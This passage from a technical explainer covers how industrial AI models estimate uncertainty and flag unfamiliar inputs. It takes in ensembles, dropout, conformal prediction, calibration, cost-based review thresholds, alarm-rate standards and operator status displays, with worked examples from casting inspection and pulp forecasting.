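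Forecasting models have a related problem, because a ReLU network tends to continue whatever trend it learned at the edge of its training data. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that adding layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in a layer to a standard average and spread, keeps the expected output within bounds however far the input is from the training data. The proof covers infinitely wide networks, and small ones behaved the same way in tests on simple curves. Bounded output protects a controller from extreme values, but it doesn't warn the operator that the input is unfamiliar. Operators may even find it harder to recognise a wrong forecast when it levels off at a plausible value than when it goes off the scale.

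### Disagreement within an ensemble

A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommended five. Each network starts from different random weights and receives the same data in a different order, and the ensemble's answer is the average of their predicted probabilities. Training each network on a random resample of the data was meant to make them differ more, but it made the results worse. A typical resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

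All the networks fit the training data, so they usually agree on inputs close to it. On inputs far from it, nothing in the training forces them to agree. To separate disagreement from ambiguity, engineers use entropy, which measures how evenly a set of shares is spread:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when two classes split it equally. The entropy of the networks' averaged probabilities gives the total uncertainty. The average of the networks' separate entropies gives the part that comes from ambiguity, and the rest comes from disagreement between the networks.

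The table shows invented outputs from four networks for three castings. Each network divides its output between "scratch" and "good", and the columns show the share for "scratch".

| Casting | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Average | Total | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scratch | 98% | 97% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Scratch at the tolerance limit | 52% | 47% | 50% | 51% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
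| Crack, absent from training | 98% | 3% | 96% | 3% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

The borderline scratch and the crack have the same average prediction, so an operator who saw only "50% scratch" could not tell them apart. Every network gives a probability near 50% for the borderline scratch, while for the crack some give nearly 100% and others nearly 0%. The borderline scratch needs a clearer tolerance rule or a better measurement.

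Ordinary output scores do not reliably distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar but ambiguous ones. Li and colleagues compared unfamiliar photographs with familiar ones that show several objects and so have more than one right label. Scores from a single network were more uncertain for the unfamiliar photograph in only about 60% of pairs.

An ensemble can still miss the crack. If all four networks classify it as a scratch with 98% confidence, their outputs look just like those for the clear scratch. This can happen because the networks share their training data and can all learn to ignore the same features.

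For forecasts, each network predicts a value and the variance of the noise around it. The total variance is the average noise variance plus the variance of the predicted values. Suppose five networks forecast the kappa number of pulp, a measure of how much lignin remains after cooking, as 26, 28, 30, 32 and 34, each with a noise variance of 1. The average forecast is 30 and the variance of the forecasts is 8, so the total variance is 9 and the standard deviation is 3. Most of this uncertainty comes from disagreement between the networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that using only the spread of the forecasts, a common shortcut, gave worse uncertainty estimates than also learning the noise.

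### Many answers from one network

Training an ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one network. Bosco considers ensembles unsuitable for small devices mounted on a machine, because these devices would have to store and run every network.

A Bayesian network needs only one set of layers, but gives each weight a range of plausible values. For every input, software draws several sets of weights at random, runs the network with each and compares the answers. Computing the ranges exactly is impractical for large networks, so engineers use approximations. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), Bayesian networks have consistently performed worse than ensembles in benchmarks. A likely reason cited in the survey is that many quite different sets of weights fit the training data equally well, but the usual approximations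 explore only weights close to one of those sets. The networks in an ensemble start from different random weights, so they are more likely to arrive at different sets.

Monte Carlo dropout is easier to set up. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed leaving it on, running the same input many times and treating the variation in the answers as a measure of uncertainty. They showed that this approximates a Bayesian calculation. The method works with any network that already uses dropout.

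Researchers dispute whether Monte Carlo dropout measures what the model doesn't know. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues objected that a genuine Bayesian estimate has to depend on the data, while engineers often fix the dropout rate in advance. *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025), a review of methods for modelling vibrating structures, warns that dropout's uncertainty estimates are poorly calibrated. They can grow just because the input values are large, and their scale can vary between datasets. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) compared the method with two Bayesian benchmarks, in gaps within the training range and beyond its edge, and concluded that its estimates are unreliable.

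### Print defects on shaver chassis

Sapoutzoglou and colleagues compared an ensemble of five networks with a partly Bayesian network at the Philips shaver station. The Bayesian network had fixed weights in its early layers and random weights in its last ones. Both classifiers had to distinguish fingerprints, smudged print and interrupted print. The team had ten real training images for each of the first two defects and 15 for the third, and used an image generator to bring each class up to 50, 100 or 500 images. The test set contained eight real images of each defect.

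Both methods classified all 16 test images correctly when they only had to distinguish fingerprints from smudges. With all three defects, the ensemble classified 15, 18 and 18 of the 24 images correctly as the training set grew, and the Bayesian network classified 16, 18 and 20 correctly. A lead of two images is too small to show which method is better. Both were poorly calibrated on the three-defect task. With 500 training images per class, the gap between confidence and actual accuracy averaged about 20 percentage points for the ensemble and 25 for the Bayesian network.

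There is reason to doubt the uncertainty values themselves. On the two-defect task, the Bayesian network's model uncertainty was zero in every configuration because its random runs all agreed. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues attribute this to the method and the small test set, and do not conclude that the model had nothing left to learn. More training data should reduce model uncertainty, but the ensemble's rose from 0.012 to 0.070 as the number of training images increased from 50 to 500 per class. Perhaps the networks learned different things from the additional synthetic images.

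The ensemble was also faster, taking 0.06 seconds per image compared with 0.51 for the Bayesian network. Including the earlier inspection steps, a chassis took about half a second with the ensemble and one second with the Bayesian network.

The team expects a new kind of defect to raise the model's uncertainty, so that the part is sent to a person, but has not tested this. It has images of a fourth defect, misplaced print, that was not in the classifier's training data. Running those images through both versions would be an obvious first test.

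### Hands near a robot

Where people and robots share a workspace, software may need to identify which pixels of a camera image show a hand. Jalayer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ensembles of four networks, two each of two designs, on this task in *Testing human-hand segmentation on in-distribution and out-of-distribution data in human–robot interactions*. They trained one ensemble on each of four image collections. EgoHands and Ego2Hands show everyday scenes from a head-mounted camera. HADR contains synthetic images of industrial settings, and HAGS contains real images of people working with robots, some wearing gloves.

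For the test, the team used a side camera and a helmet camera to film one or two people working beside an industrial robot arm. They selected 320 images, 20 for each combination of condition and camera, and labelled the hands manually. The uncertainty score was the mean entropy of the averaged shares across all pixels that the ensemble labelled as hand. An output was flagged if its score would have been an outlier among the scores for held-out images from the ensemble's training collection.

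The table shows the share of images flagged in four conditions, all with a cluttered background. The last column shows the overlap between predicted and true hand areas in blurred images, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Training collection | One person, bare hands | Two people, gloves | Two people, rare gestures | Motion blur | Overlap in blurred images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoHands | 0% | 41% | 51% | 4% | 0.10 |
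| Ego2Hands | 2% | 65% | 37% | 3% | 0.12 |
| HADR | 0% | 92% | 99% | 17% | 0.24 |
| HAGS | 0% | 65% | 98% | 50% | 0.28 |

The ensembles trained on industrial images flagged almost every rare gesture, such as interlocked fingers. Fast-moving hands were much harder. The EgoHands ensemble found very little of the blurred hands and flagged only 4% of the images. It performed worse on these images than on sharp images of bare hands but was more certain, with an average entropy on the true hand pixels of 0.13 compared with 0.22.

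Part of the problem is that the score covers only pixels that the ensemble labels as hand, so a hand that it misses completely cannot raise the score. For a robot that must avoid people, a missed hand is probably the most dangerous error. The score is also a total entropy, so it cannot distinguish a blurred image from an unfamiliar gesture, whereas a measure of disagreement among the ensemble's models might.

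Jalayer and colleagues consider it a success that the system flagged almost no images of bare hands, because those images counted as familiar. That seems generous, given how sharply accuracy fell in the new workplace. All four ensembles had reached an overlap above 0.80 on held-out images from their own collections, but they scored only 0.32 to 0.48 on bare hands beside the robot. The system is fast enough for live use, processing 38 images per second on a powerful desktop graphics card.

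### Running the model again on altered inputs

An ensemble shows whether the answer depends on random differences in training, while a stability test checks whether it depends on irrelevant details of the input. For an image of a casting, software makes several copies, turning one by a degree, shifting another by three pixels and brightening a third by 2%. It runs the model on every copy and counts how often the answer stays the same. If the model labels seven of ten copies "good" and three "dent", the agreement is 70%. For a forecast, the software adds random changes to the sensor readings, about as large as each sensor's measurement error, and records how much the forecasts vary.

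The changes must not alter the right answer. A strong blur could erase a hairline scratch, and the model would then be right to change its answer. Time is less of a problem at a camera station. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya's steel model needs 0.06 seconds per image on a laptop processor, so the original and ten altered copies would take about two-thirds of a second, well within a three-second cycle.

Stability tests are good at finding inputs close to the boundary between two classes, such as the casting whose label changes from "good" to "dent" when it is turned by one degree. They are much less suited to unfamiliar inputs, which may lie far from any boundary. In the bearing example, the wrongly scaled reading of 10 has a top share of 99.995%, and the share stays above 99.99% when the reading is lowered by 5%. Bosco, who uses the standard name "test-time augmentation", rates the method's effectiveness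 as limited and notes that changes that expose unfamiliar inputs are hard to devise.

Engineers can also test a model on altered images before it goes into use, to learn what conditions it tolerates. When Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya applied a mild combination of synthetic image faults, the steel model's accuracy fell from 99% to 88%, and with stronger faults it fell below 40%. Such a test shows how much a dirty lens or a failing lamp could reduce accuracy, but it doesn't reveal whether a particular image is unreliable once the model is in use.

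### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Split conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a band around each new forecast. It works with any model and does not require the errors to follow a bell curve. Engineers set aside some records that played no part in training, which is why the name includes "split". They run the model on those records and sort the absolute errors from smallest to largest. With n errors and a permitted miss rate α, the half-width of the band is the k-th smallest error, where

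k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Suppose a pulp mill has 99 past errors for its kappa forecast and needs a band that contains the true value 90% of the time. Then k is (99 + 1) × 0.9, or 90. If the 90th smallest error is 2.4, a forecast of 30 gets a band from 27.6 to 32.4.

The guarantee holds because the new, still unknown error, if it comes from the same conditions as the 99 old ones, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, which puts the true value inside the band. The 90% is an average over all the sets of 99 errors the mill might have collected, and the rate for any one set typically differs from it by about three percentage points. With fewer than nine past errors, no finite band can meet the target.

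A classifier can return a set of labels in the same way. For each held-out image, the error is 1 minus the share the model gave the right label. If the 90th smallest error is 0.6, the set includes every label with a share of at least 40%. A clear scratch gets a single label, and a borderline casting split 50–50 gets both "good" and "scratch". If the shares are 38%, 35% and 27%, the set is empty, which can serve as a warning. But if an overconfident classifier gives "scratch" a 98% share for an image of a crack, the set still contains only "scratch".

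The coverage guarantee depends on new cases resembling the old ones. If the mill switches to a different species of wood and the errors, which used to follow a bell curve centred on zero, become twice as large, the same band contains the true value only about 59% of the time. If instead every forecast shifts by two of the old standard deviations, coverage falls to 36%. The band's width stays at 2.4 in both cases, so the operator sees nothing unusual. Even a valid guarantee can hide failures on rare inputs. At the station with 10,000 castings, 50 unfamiliar parts make up 0.5% of the total, so the prediction sets could miss the right answer on all 50 and still meet a 90% target.

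One fix is to make the band's width depend on the input. Engineers divide each past error by the ensemble's spread for that forecast, then multiply the spread of each new forecast by the 90th smallest ratio. If that ratio is 1.8, a forecast with a spread of 1 gets a band of ±1.8 and one with a spread of 4 gets ±7.2. Unfamiliar inputs then tend to get wider bands, if the networks disagree about them. The guarantee still depends on conditions staying the same.

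Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a known change in the mix of inputs. If spruce chips are now three times as common as in the old records, past errors on spruce count three times as much. This restores the guarantee when the weights are right and the relation between input and result has not changed, so it does not cover concept drift. An input with almost no counterpart in the old records gets such a large weight that the band becomes infinite, which is useless as a forecast but shows that the records cannot support a finite band.

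A third method, adaptive conformal inference, adjusts the band as results come in. After each forecast it updates the permitted miss rate:

new α = old α + γ × (target − miss)

"Miss" is 1 if the true value fell outside the band and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 0.10 and γ of 0.02, a miss lowers α from 0.10 to 0.082, which widens the next band, and a hit raises it from 0.10 to 0.102. Over the long run, the miss rate approaches the target even if conditions drift. But the method needs the true value soon after each forecast. A mill that gets its laboratory result hours later would adjust hours late, and the first unfamiliar batch would get no protection.

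### Agreement between a language model's answers

Language-model assistants that answer operators' questions or write up inspection results produce text one piece at a time, using softmax to assign a probability to each possible next piece. These probabilities reflect wording more than content. For example, "Clear the jam, then press reset" and "Remove the blockage before resetting" give the same instruction, but the model splits probability between them.

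Even when a language model chooses from a fixed list of answers, softmax is a weak guide to whether an input is familiar. Li and colleagues tested a model that was 96% accurate at judging how two sentences relate. When they set the softmax threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs, it also accepted at least 92% of the inputs from two other collections. One of those collections posed the same task, so the model may have answered many of its inputs correctly.

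For free text, a common approach is to ask the same question several times with some randomness switched on and compare what the answers mean. Software, often a second language model, groups answers that have the same meaning. The entropy of the group sizes, known as semantic entropy, is the uncertainty measure. Suppose an operator asks what to do about a fault code and the assistant generates ten answers. If nine give the same instruction, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If the answers fall into groups of four, three and three, it is 1.57 bits, and the operator should check the manual. With the randomness switched off, all ten answers would usually be identical, and the entropy would be zero whether or not they were right.

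Comparing repeated answers reveals details that the model invents, because these tend to vary, but it misses errors that the model repeats. If the assistant relies on the manual for an older version of the machine, it may give the same outdated tightening torque ten times, again with an entropy of zero. An ensemble has the same weakness when its networks share a gap in their data, but the problem is worse here because all ten answers come from one network. Rewording the question may expose some fragile answers, but detecting a consistent error requires comparing the answer with something outside the model, such as the current manual or a measurement.

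Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya built a check of this kind into their steel system. A language model writes the inspection report, and software compares the text with the stored record of the defect class, confidence, severity and decision. If anything is missing or contradictory, a fixed template replaces the report. All 100 reports in their test passed. The check prevents the language model from altering the result, but it doesn't test whether the classifier's record is correct. If the classifier mistakes a crack for a scratch, a fluent report describing a scratch still passes and reaches the operator.

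## Turning a score into a flag: calibration, thresholds and false alarms

The operator needs to know whether to check a part, so engineers set a threshold that turns a novelty score or confidence into a flag. The right threshold depends on the cost of a mistake, the cost of a check and, for confidence, whether predictions made with 93% confidence are correct 93% of the time.

### Measuring and repairing calibration

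Engineers measure calibration on labelled images that the model did not train on. They sort the model's answers into bins by confidence, then compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. A reliability diagram plots that share against average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number:

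ECE = (n₁/n) × |a₁ − c₁| + (n₂/n) × |a₂ − c₂| + … + (n_B/n) × |a_B − c_B|

Here n is the total number of answers, B is the number of bins, and n₁, a₁ and c₁ are the first bin's count, accuracy and average confidence, with the other bins numbered the same way. Suppose a model's answers for 1,000 castings fall into three bins. The first holds 600 answers with 97% average confidence and 95% accuracy, the second 300 with 85% and 75%, and the third 100 with 60% and 55%. The gaps are 2, 10 and 5 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 5, or 4.7 points.

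ECE needs a lot of test images. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used 15 bins in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. With that many bins, the 24 test images from the shaver station would average fewer than two per bin, so the gaps of 20 and 25 points found there are rough estimates. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) warns that ECE depends on the choice of bins and can make an uninformative model look good. A model that gives every casting a confidence of 80% and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0, although its confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers.

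The Brier score exposes this weakness. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The constant model scores 0.16. An equally accurate model that assigns 95% confidence to three quarters of the castings and 35% to the rest, and is right at those rates, scores 0.09.

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. It divides every class score by a constant T before the softmax step:

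pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T))

With T = 2, scores of 5, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 82.1% instead of 97.6%. Software tries different values of T on held-out images and keeps the one that best fits the right answers. The top class never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Guo's group used this method to reduce the ECE of one large network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

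Their networks were overconfident, but newer ones may be underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three recent image networks gave confidence scores that were too low on familiar photographs. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of one of them, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. The steel-defect model is also underconfident, and a T below 1 would raise its confidence.

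Recalibration can also make a model's decisions worse if the plant has too few images to fit it. Megahed and Chen (2026), in *Beyond CLIP*, tested three image models on five manufacturing tasks and recalibrated their defect probabilities with Platt scaling, a relative of temperature scaling that fits two constants. The Brier score improved in 13 of 15 combinations of model and task. For metal pans, however, they had only ten images per class and no separate set for recalibration. The accuracy of CLIP, a general model trained on web images and captions, fell from 91% to 64%. CLIP still scored nearly every defective pan above every good one, but the recalibrated probabilities for most defective pans were below the 50% cut-off, so it detected only 11 of the 39.

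### Why the repair may not hold on unfamiliar inputs

Guo and colleagues assumed that the images used for the repair and those met later come from the same source. A new kind of dent breaks that assumption even though "dent" is still the right answer. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) studied this situation using everyday photographs in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*. They trained networks to recognise broad categories from some members of each, then tested them on other members.

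On the largest collection, one network's accuracy fell from 91% on the familiar members to 61% on the new ones, while its average confidence fell only from 93% to 82%. Temperature scaling fitted on the familiar members reduced their expected calibration error (ECE) to 1.4 points, but reduced the ECE on the new members only from 21.7 to 17.8 points. A temperature fitted on the new members would have removed most of the gap between confidence and accuracy, but a plant can't fit one without knowing which inputs are new.

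The team also blurred and otherwise degraded familiar images until accuracy fell as much as it had for new members of a category. Confidence dropped by 17 points on average for the degraded images, compared with 10 for sharp images of the new members. A casting model that behaved the same way would give some warning of a dirty lens but much less of a new type of dent.

With the number of images per category held fixed, training on four kinds instead of one narrowed the calibration gap between familiar and new members of a category from 31 points to 23. A plant that can label only 200 more dents should probably include several kinds of dent.

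Temperature scaling can also fail when images are visibly degraded. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite images, a temperature fitted on clear images barely changed the expected calibration error (ECE) under cloud, which went from 0.400 to 0.403. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling worsened the calibration of a network called EVA on severely degraded images, adding 0.034 to its ECE at the highest severity. The scaling probably removed underconfidence that had partly offset EVA's loss of accuracy.

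### When a check is worth its cost

Once a plant has a believable chance of error, e, the choice of threshold is a matter of arithmetic. Acting on the answer costs e × C_error on average, where C_error is the cost of a wrong decision. A review costs C_review, whatever the answer. The review is cheaper when

e × C_error > C_review, or e > C_review / C_error

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, credit this rule to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. If a review costs 1 euro and a wrong decision costs 20, the threshold is a 5% chance of error, so the station should act on the model's answer only when its confidence is at least 95%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact confidence beyond the threshold makes no difference. Confusing 97% with 99% therefore does no harm, but confidence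 has to be accurate around 95%.

False rejects and false accepts rarely cost the same. At the shaver station, a false reject wastes a good product, and a false accept lets a defect continue down the line. Suppose a casting costs 1 euro to review, 4 euros to scrap and 100 euros if it reaches a customer with a defect. Review is cheaper than accepting the casting when the chance of a defect is above 1%, and cheaper than scrapping it when that chance is below 75%, so the operator should check castings between those two limits.

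A threshold set without considering costs can waste a lot of money. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya set the steel model's threshold by hand at 90% confidence, which sent 237 of the 270 test images to a person. The model had misclassified only two of them. At 1 euro per review and 20 per mistake, the plant would spend 237 euros on reviews to avoid 40 euros in mistakes. A threshold of 60% would have sent 14 images for review and still caught both errors, although nobody could have known that before seeing the test results. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya recommend recalibrating and choosing new thresholds for each plant.

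*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated chances contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds help if the model is overconfident about scratches but not about dents, but they don't help with a crack that the model calls a scratch with 98% confidence, because the casting still passes the 95% threshold.

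For this reason, a station usually needs two thresholds, one for ambiguous inputs and one for unfamiliar ones. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) note in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that a novelty check can run as a separate filter in front of the model, so engineers can add it to an existing system. But the check's score is a distance, so Chow's rule doesn't apply to it directly. When engineers have few or no examples of unfamiliar parts, they commonly set the check's threshold by the share of familiar images they are willing to flag, such as 2%.

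### Reviewers who make mistakes

The threshold of 5% also assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is wrong with probability h, a review costs C_review + h × C_error on average, and the rule becomes

e > C_review / C_error + h

If the reviewer is wrong 3% of the time, the threshold rises from 5% to 8%. This error rate, h, also depends on the part. If inspectors are wrong 45% of the time about scratches at the tolerance limit, the threshold for those scratches is 50%. Sending them a casting on which the model has a 50% chance of being wrong gains nothing, and the plant would do better to buy a depth gauge. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) makes the general point that handing over a case is useful only where the person does better than the model.

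The reviewer's error rate can also change during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading breast scans, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper presents a system that tracks the reviewer's recent record and passes on fewer cases when that record worsens. In tests with simulated reviewers, it outperformed systems that assume a constant reviewer. Its rule hands over a case whenever the reviewer is at least as likely as the model to be right. The rule doesn't include a review cost, so a plant would have to add one.

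*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the cost of a review as dependent on the queue. An operator who needs 30 seconds per casting can review the first flag of the hour immediately, but a flag that arrives behind ten others waits five minutes, during which the line makes about 100 more castings.

### Error rate against share of cases answered

Some plants cannot put a price on a mistake, for example when it could injure someone. Franc and colleagues describe two ways to set a threshold without one. The plant can fix the highest error rate it will accept and let the model answer as many cases as possible within that limit. Or it can fix the share of cases the model must answer, called coverage, and make the error rate as low as possible. They proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, in which the plant ranks cases by expected loss and sends those above a cut-off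 to a person.

Engineers can compare thresholds on a plot of error rate against coverage, the share of cases the model answers. Software ranks the test cases from most to least confident, then calculates the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. If confidence is informative, the curve starts low and rises as the model answers more doubtful cases. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the same plot with the rejected share on the horizontal axis. If a station has time to review 100 of every 10,000 castings, engineers would read the error rate at 99% coverage.

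The steel model's error rate is 0.7% when it answers for every image and zero at 95% coverage, which corresponds to the 60% threshold. It is also zero at 12% coverage, but that estimate uses only 33 images, so the true error rate could be as high as 10.6%. Estimates at the low-coverage end of the curve are always the least certain because they use the fewest cases.

The curve depends only on how the model ranks the cases by doubt. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) notes that temperature scaling leaves that ranking unchanged in a model with two classes, so it doesn't help a plant that sends its most doubtful 1% of cases to a person. The ranking gets worse on unfamiliar inputs. In Su and colleagues' tests, the area under the curve (smaller is better) was 2.3 to 18 times as large for new members of a category as for familiar ones. When a threshold on the highest softmax probability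 was set to flag 5% of the familiar images, it flagged only 12% to 16% of the new ones in three of the collections and 6% in another.

### Why most flags can be false

The inspection station described earlier checks 10,000 castings in a shift, 50 of which are unlike anything in the training data. If a good novelty detector catches 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it raises 45 correct flags and 199 false alarms. Only about 18% of the 244 flags are correct.

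In general, if a share π of the parts is unfamiliar, d is the share of those that the detector catches and f is the share of the rest that it flags, then

share of flags that are true = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

This share falls as unfamiliar parts become rarer. With 5 in 10,000, the same detector raises about 4.5 true flags and 200 false ones per shift, so about 2% of its flags are true. A plant that improves its process therefore makes its flags less trustworthy. To make half the flags true without losing any detections, the engineers would have to cut f to 0.45% with 50 unfamiliar parts per 10,000 and to 0.045% with 5.

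Reviewing flags can save money even when most of them are false. This example uses the earlier prices and assumes that the model would get every unfamiliar casting wrong and every other casting right. With 50 unfamiliar parts in a shift, 244 reviews cost 244 euros and prevent 900 euros' worth of mistakes. With 5, the reviews cost about 204 euros and prevent only 90 euros' worth. The break-even point is roughly 12 unfamiliar parts per shift, where about 5% of flags are true, which matches Chow's threshold. The assumption favors the detector, since the model might correctly pass a sound casting that has an odd reflection. The calculation also assumes that the operator checks every flag with equal care, but people may become less careful after a run of false ones.

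### Thresholds that go stale

A threshold's false alarm rate can change when conditions differ from those in which engineers set it. Suppose the novelty scores of familiar castings follow a bell curve, and the threshold flags the highest 2%. If an ageing lamp raises every score by half a standard deviation, the share flagged rises to 6%, or about 600 false flags in a shift of 10,000 familiar castings. If the lamp raises scores by a full standard deviation, the share rises to nearly 15%.

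A drop in scores is harder to notice than a rise because it looks like an improvement. If a slightly blurred lens lowers every score by half a standard deviation, false flags fall from 199 to about 50. The detector probably also catches fewer unfamiliar castings, because their scores fall too. An unexplained change in the flag rate, in either direction, is a reason to test the threshold again.

A plant can't tell from flag rates alone how many errors the detector misses. Operators who review only flagged parts don't learn the right answer for the rest, so to estimate the misses, the plant also has to check a random sample of unflagged parts. Published tests are little help because most use a fixed set of images. Megahed and Chen, for example, caution that their images came from fairly stable conditions and that lighting and equipment may change in production.

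### Fewer nuisance alarms

Process plants had too many alarms long before they had AI models, and their engineers developed ways to reduce them. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of these methods. Many nuisance alarms are "chattering" alarms, which switch on and off as a reading hovers around its limit.

- A delay raises the alarm only if the reading stays beyond its limit for a set time. If 2% of readings cross the limit by chance and independently of one another, three in a row do so only 8 times in a million. Successive readings in a real process are related, so the gain is smaller.
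- A dead-band uses separate limits for switching on and off. For example, a flag might appear when a forecast's uncertainty exceeds 10 and clear only when it drops below 8.
- A filter smooths the signal. Averaging ten independent readings cuts random noise by about two thirds but makes the alarm slower.
- Grouping turns related alarms into one. Herdt and colleagues cite an analysis of a three-day flood of alarms in which two main alarms would have been enough.

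These methods suit a forecasting model, whose inputs arrive as a continuous stream. At the pulp digester, for example, a delay of a few minutes does little harm. The methods work less well for camera inspection, where each casting is a separate object. A delay of three castings would suppress the flag on a single cracked one. The station could instead take three pictures of the same casting, which would reduce flags caused by camera noise but not those caused by harmless oddities in the casting itself. Grouping works well when 30 castings in a row cross the threshold, because one message to check the lens is more useful than 30 flags. Separate thresholds for each product would also prevent a burst of flags at every changeover.

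Herdt's team took the more unusual approach of toning down alarms that the operator already expects. They had 24 engineering students watch simulated plant readings while keeping a tank at the right level. The software muted an alarm's sound and dimmed its highlight if an eye tracker showed that the student had looked repeatedly at the reading just beforehand and the reading's behaviour also suggested that an alarm was coming. The students preferred this to ordinary alarms, but it did not significantly improve their control of the tank. It would probably do little for unfamiliar castings, which an operator cannot anticipate.

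### How many alarms one operator can handle

Three documents set the usual targets for alarm rates: ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation; IEC 62682, an international standard that builds on it; and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users. The table shows how EEMUA rates the average number of alarms per operator in steady operation, along with the equivalent number for an eight-hour shift.

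| Average rate | Alarms per shift | EEMUA 191 rating |
|---|---|---|
| More than one per minute | more than 480 | very likely to be unacceptable |
| One every 2 minutes | 240 | likely to be over-demanding |
| One every 5 minutes | 96 | manageable |
| Less than one every 10 minutes | fewer than 48 | very likely to be acceptable |

ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 both set a target of about 6 alarms an hour and treat about 12 as the most an operator can manage. Both also define a flood as more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes, and floods should occupy less than 1% of the time.

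The casting station's 244 flags average one every two minutes. To reach the "manageable" level while still catching 45 unfamiliar parts, the detector could wrongly flag only about 51 castings, or 0.5%. The "acceptable" level would allow only two or three wrong flags. Raising the threshold alone won't achieve this, because the detector would also miss more unfamiliar parts. The targets come from control rooms, where an alarm may take several minutes to investigate, so an operator who can judge a casting at a glance might cope with more. But that operator may also have other alarms to handle, and the limits apply to all alarms combined.

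Whether the flags belong in that total depends on what the operator has to do. Herdt and colleagues quote a definition under which an alarm indicates an "equipment malfunction, process deviation, or abnormal condition requiring a response". A flag that tells the operator to pull the casting and inspect it meets this definition, but a message such as "model uncertain" with no action attached does not. The plant should record such messages for engineers to study later instead of sounding them at the station. If they flash or beep there anyway, they should be counted, because they interrupt the operator just as alarms would.

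## How the signal is shown to operators

A flag can be shown as a light, a number, a shaded curve or a sentence. The operator has to interpret each of these, and some take much more interpretation than others. Plants can build on symbols operators already know, because their instruments have marked doubtful readings for decades.

### Status signals that plants already use

A modern flow meter can produce dozens of diagnostic messages, most of which mean little to an operator. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, therefore recommends in NE 107 that each device reduce its messages to four states with fixed colours and symbols. The detailed messages go to maintenance staff. NAMUR wrote the recommendation for instruments, and the last column of the table shows how a plant could extend it to an AI model.

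| NE 107 state | Colour | Meaning for an instrument | Possible meaning for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | red | a fault has made the output invalid | the camera or the software has stopped |
| Function check | orange | the output is temporarily invalid because someone is working on the device | engineers are testing or retraining the model |
| Out of specification | yellow | conditions are outside the permitted range, so the error is probably larger than usual | the input is unlike the training data |
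| Maintenance required | blue | the output is still valid, but wear will soon affect it | a drift test has crossed its limit |

"Out of specification" is the closest match to an unfamiliar input. A flow meter may show this status when, for example, the liquid is hotter than the manufacturer allows for. It still gives a reading, which may be right. Similarly, a model given an unfamiliar image still produces a result that may be right. Nobody can define a permitted range of casting images the way a manufacturer lists a permitted temperature range on a data sheet, so a threshold on the novelty score has to serve as the limit.

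OPC UA, a widely used standard for exchanging data between machines and software, attaches a status code to each value. The first two bits of the code mark the value as good, uncertain or bad. Other bits can give a reason, such as an inaccurate sensor or too few good sources behind a calculated value. A control system can show uncertain values in a different colour, and engineers can decide whether an automatic controller may keep using them.

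A model could send its flag the same way. At the pulp mill, the forecasting software would publish a kappa number of 30 with the status "good" when the novelty score is below its threshold and "uncertain" when it is above. Operators would see the status change on a screen they already use. The plant's data archive would store the status with the value, so engineers could later compare the flagged forecasts with laboratory results.

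This only works if the status comes from a check on the model's inputs as a group. In the earlier example of a high temperature with a low pressure, both sensors would report "good". OPC UA's list of reasons also covers only instrument and communication faults, not inputs unlike the training data. To distinguish an unfamiliar input from an ambiguous one, a plant would have to publish the reason as a separate value.

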